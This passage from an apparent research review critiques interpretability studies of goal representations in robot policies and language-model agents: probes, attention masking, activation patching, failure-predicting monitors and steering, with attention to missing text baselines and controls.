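Jiang and colleagues next tested whether the policies' activations still encoded the name of the new object. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all the words of the instruction, then trained one probe to predict the object named in the current instruction and another to predict the scene. They used 60 simulated conditions (ten scenes with six possible objects each) and 36 real ones.

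On held-out conditions, the probes' accuracy was essentially perfect for the object and near its ceiling for the scene, though the individual scores appear only in a chart. The probes did equally well on versions of the policies from before the final training on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't mention a prompt-text baseline, shuffled labels or a control task.

A text baseline would have identified the object with 100% accuracy. Every instruction follows the template "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the object's name varies. The simulated set contains ten names, six times each, and a classifier based on word counts needs only one example of each. The probe also used activations from the token positions of the instruction, where information about the name is most likely to remain. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the policy has adopted the object as its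 goal.

The probe results are evidence for the narrower claim that Jiang and colleagues make. The robot could have fetched the wrong thing because the name had disappeared from these activations, but the probes rule that out. A text baseline would not change this, because the argument requires only that the name is still in the activations, whether as part of a processed goal or as a copied word.

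The scene probe is more informative about what the network computes. Each object appears in six of the ten simulated scenes, so a probe using only the instruction could identify the scene at most about one time in six. A near-perfect score means information from the camera images has moved into the activations at the instruction's positions.

Further analysis suggests that training on the tasks gave the scene more weight there. Jiang and colleagues broke π0.5's activations down into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the named object could explain:

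U_target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

They calculated U_scene in the same way, with the roles reversed. From the second layer onwards, all 12 components had a lower U_target and a higher U_scene after training. This fits the robots' tendency to act on the scene, but Jiang and colleagues say it doesn't establish a cause.

### Measuring attention and blocking it

These networks move information between positions through attention, which gives each position a weighted mixture of information from the others. Jiang and colleagues estimated how much the instruction contributes to the robot's movements by adding up these weighted contributions and calculating the instruction's share of the total. For π0.5, the share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots), and 9.7% on the real robot. In one example, the instruction changed from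 tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the name of the sauce stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

The instruction's share is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the size of a contribution need not match its effect on the outcome. In the same study, the share hardly varied across LIBERO's sets of tasks, but a random sentence reduced π0.5's success by between 15% and 88% of its original level, depending on the set. On RoboTwin, where the share was far smaller, the reduction was still about a third.

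Dongre and colleagues also measured attention, calculating for each reply what share of it went to the words that defined the model's task. This share declined steadily over long conversations in every model they tested. To test whether the decline causes forgetting or only accompanies it, they applied a mask that stops each position from attending to anything more than a fixed number of tokens back. Once the conversation was long enough, the mask completely blocked attention to the task description.

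With the mask in place, the language model Mistral's recall of 20 facts fell from nearly perfect to 11%. The drop came at the turn the researchers had calculated from the window's size, which is good evidence that losing access to the masked text caused it. But the mask also hides all other text of the same age, so it isn't specific to the goal. A stricter control would hide an equally long stretch of small talk and leave the task description visible.

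Some of the masked models failed even though probes could still predict their success or failure from the activations. Dongre and colleagues leave open whether the models use this information. The result also shows that a language model may depend heavily on rereading its goal, which matters for steering.

### A language model that does follow the written goal

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no inner walls to a full maze. At every step, the model was given a text drawing of the whole grid, with a letter for each square, and answered with one move. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Walls made a bigger difference than size, lowering the share of optimal moves from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes.

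They also mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected any measure of performance. The swap resembles the test that the robots failed, because it moves the goal and leaves the walls in place. The language model headed for the goal's new position about as successfully as for the old one, so its behaviour depends on where the prompt places the goal.

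Other objects can distract it. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time, where an agent with no preference would average 50%. (Arghal and colleagues give no figure for how often it took the same route when the key was missing.)

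Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The model may instead have followed its instructions too broadly, since the prompt contains a long passage on how keys work, including that a key is necessary for opening a door. Removing this passage on grids without a door would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Decoding the map and the plan

The probes read activations at three positions between the end of the prompt and the start of the model's reasoning. These positions hold formatting markers that are the same in every prompt, so any information about the grid must have come from elsewhere in the text. A successful probe is therefore somewhat more interesting here than in the robot study, because it shows that the network has gathered information about the grid by the time it starts to work out its answer.

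For each square, the probe received the activations and the square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A nonlinear probe was right for 69% to 75% of squares, depending on the size of the grid, and a linear one for 20% to 39%. The nonlinear probe marked too many squares near the true position as "goal". When Arghal and colleagues took only the most probable square, the probe found the exact location of both agent and goal at least 80% of the time on the smallest grids, but no more than 40% of the time on the largest. The average error stayed below two squares.

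They conclude from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. This doesn't follow, because the linear probe had almost no chance of drawing a map. Its score for "goal" in a given square is

w · g + ax + by + c

where g is the activations and x and y are the coordinates. The activations raise or lower this score by the same amount in every square, so they can't favour one square over another. The probe would struggle even if two activations contained the goal's exact row and column. A fairer linear test would predict the row and column directly from the activations. The one quantity that the team did predict without coordinates, the distance to the goal, gave no sign of a nonlinear code: the linear probe explained 42% of its variance before reasoning and the nonlinear one 40%.

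There was also no baseline on the grid's text, and one would have scored perfectly, since a short program can find the letter G. An untrained copy of the network and a probe given only the coordinates would be more useful controls. The coordinate probe could learn that border squares are usually walls, which would account for some of the accuracy.

After the model had written out its reasoning, the probes' overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares they found fell from 83% to 56%. Another decoder's accuracy in predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal representations from the layout of the grid towards its next action.

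This is plausible, but by then the model has usually chosen a move in its written reasoning, so the transcript would be a very strong baseline. The researchers compared the decoder only with random guessing, which is right 25% of the time for one move and 0.25ᴺ of the time for N moves, so it is too easy to beat on longer plans. Before the model began reasoning, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, but a rule such as "keep going in the same direction" would also beat guessing. The researchers did find that larger decoders were not consistently better, which makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze itself.

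### Does the decoded map explain the agent's moves?

If the agent acts on an internal map, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid wherever the two differ. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map, which fits this prediction. But overall, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The decoded map therefore looks more like an imprecise copy of the information the agent uses than the map it follows.

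Some of the 57.9% is also due to chance. In open areas, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to a goal, so a mistaken move will sometimes fit a wrong map by luck. Moving the decoded goal the same distance in a random direction would show how often this happens.

The interventions were inconclusive. On 7-by-7 grids, the team moved the agent or the goal so that the correct move changed, then copied activations from one version of the grid to the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even when the team copied the activations for the whole grid drawing. Copying at all layers at once did change the move. In 144 control runs, where the correct move was the same in both versions, the model's move stayed the same.

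Copying every layer at the grid's positions is almost the same as editing the prompt, so its success mainly confirms that the model reads the grid. Arghal and colleagues write that the all-layer version worked only at those positions and at the position just before the answer. If so, replacing everything at the positions where probes had decoded the map was not enough to change the move. The same information may be copied in many other places, or the model may go back to the grid drawing while it reasons. The link between the decoded map and the agent's behaviour remains correlational.

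### Predicting that an agent will fail

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has. *Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tries to detect such failures before they happen. Its agent is Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that alternates between written reasoning and actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

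Linear probes identified the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. They also predicted three steps in advance whether the agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.989 (AUC is another name for AUROC). The study's abstract lists an unusually thorough set of controls for the second result:

| Control | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations after linear removal of the step number | at least 0.939 at every layer |
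| Task types absent from training | 0.99 on average |
| Two new collections of episodes with different random seeds | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| A separate set of about 970 episodes | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| A different model, Llama-3-8B | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The probes also did far better than shuffled labels, a random projection of the activations, and a baseline that used the agent's behaviour. The listed controls don't include a classifier that uses the prompt or the transcript.

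This omission is decisive for the task because the prompt tells the agent what to do. A text classifier should identify the task almost perfectly and would probably beat the probe's 83.4%. The probe's score shows that much of the prompt's content can still be read from the middle of the network.

The answer is less obvious for failure, because the prompt doesn't include whether the agent will succeed. But the transcript may contain strong hints. An agent that repeats an action or keeps getting error messages is probably in trouble. The behavioural baseline may cover some of these signs, but a language model that reads the full transcript is a much stronger baseline. Removing the step number linearly also only partly controls for time step, because the activations could still encode it nonlinearly.

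The AUC fell from 0.989 to about 0.9 on new collections. That is still high, but the drop suggests that some of the original score came from details of the first collection.

Even so, it isn't clear that the probe detects a lost goal. It is trained to predict failure, and an agent can fail while pursuing the right goal, for example because it can't find the mug. The abstract reports that the directions for different kinds of failure are similar, with cosines of at least 0.79, and describes them as a single "about-to-fail" axis. A general signal of being stuck would produce this pattern. One could test for drift specifically by having people label episodes in which the agent abandoned its task, then checking whether the probe separates these from episodes in which the agent kept trying and failed.

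### A useful monitor doesn't have to explain anything

*Goal-Drift Probes* presents its probe as a monitor, which only needs to predict failures. Suppose 20 out of 100 episodes will fail, and a probe flags 16 of them along with 8 that won't. Someone who reviews the 24 flagged episodes will catch 80% of the failures, whether the probe detects a forgotten goal, a repetitive transcript or a difficult task.

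The text baseline still matters for a monitor. If a classifier on the transcript flags the same episodes as the probe, monitoring doesn't require access to the activations. The probe is worth having if it flags failures earlier or catches ones that the transcript doesn't reveal. For this purpose, tests on new episodes and new types of task matter more than any steering experiment.

The robot study shows that a monitor can predict its label accurately and still mislead a user who cares about something else. A probe that decodes the object named in the instruction from the robot's activations is almost perfectly accurate. But an operator who used it to predict what the robot would pick up after a change of instruction would be wrong on most trials, because the probe would output "milk" while the robot reached for the ketchup. To predict behaviour, the probe needs training labels that record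 what the robot actually does, on trials where this differs from the instruction.

A claim that the agent has an internal goal would still need a successful intervention, but a monitor can be excellent without one.

### Steering against the prompt

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether language-model agents will succeed in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. It also intervenes on a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for ScienceWorld, once, at the third step, where successful and failed episodes begin to diverge. The intervention targets success in general, and the agent is still doing the task in its prompt. Even if the agent succeeds more often, this doesn't show that one can replace its goal.

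Replacing a written goal is harder because the old one remains in the prompt. If a researcher steers the toy agent towards the rock when its instruction is "go to the tree", the network can still attend to the word "tree" at every later token and recover the original goal. Adding the rock direction once may therefore not have a lasting effect. The researcher could combine the two kinds of intervention by adding the rock direction and blocking attention to the instruction. The controls would be blocking attention alone, and blocking it while adding either a random vector or the direction for a third object.

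The agent's written reasoning also makes steering results harder to interpret. If the steered model writes "I should go to the rock", this sentence becomes part of its input, and the model may go to the rock because it is following its own words. The researcher could check this by deleting the sentence or by copying it into an unsteered run. If the sentence alone redirects the unsteered agent, the vector may only have changed the text, and the agent may be storing its goal there instead of in its activations.
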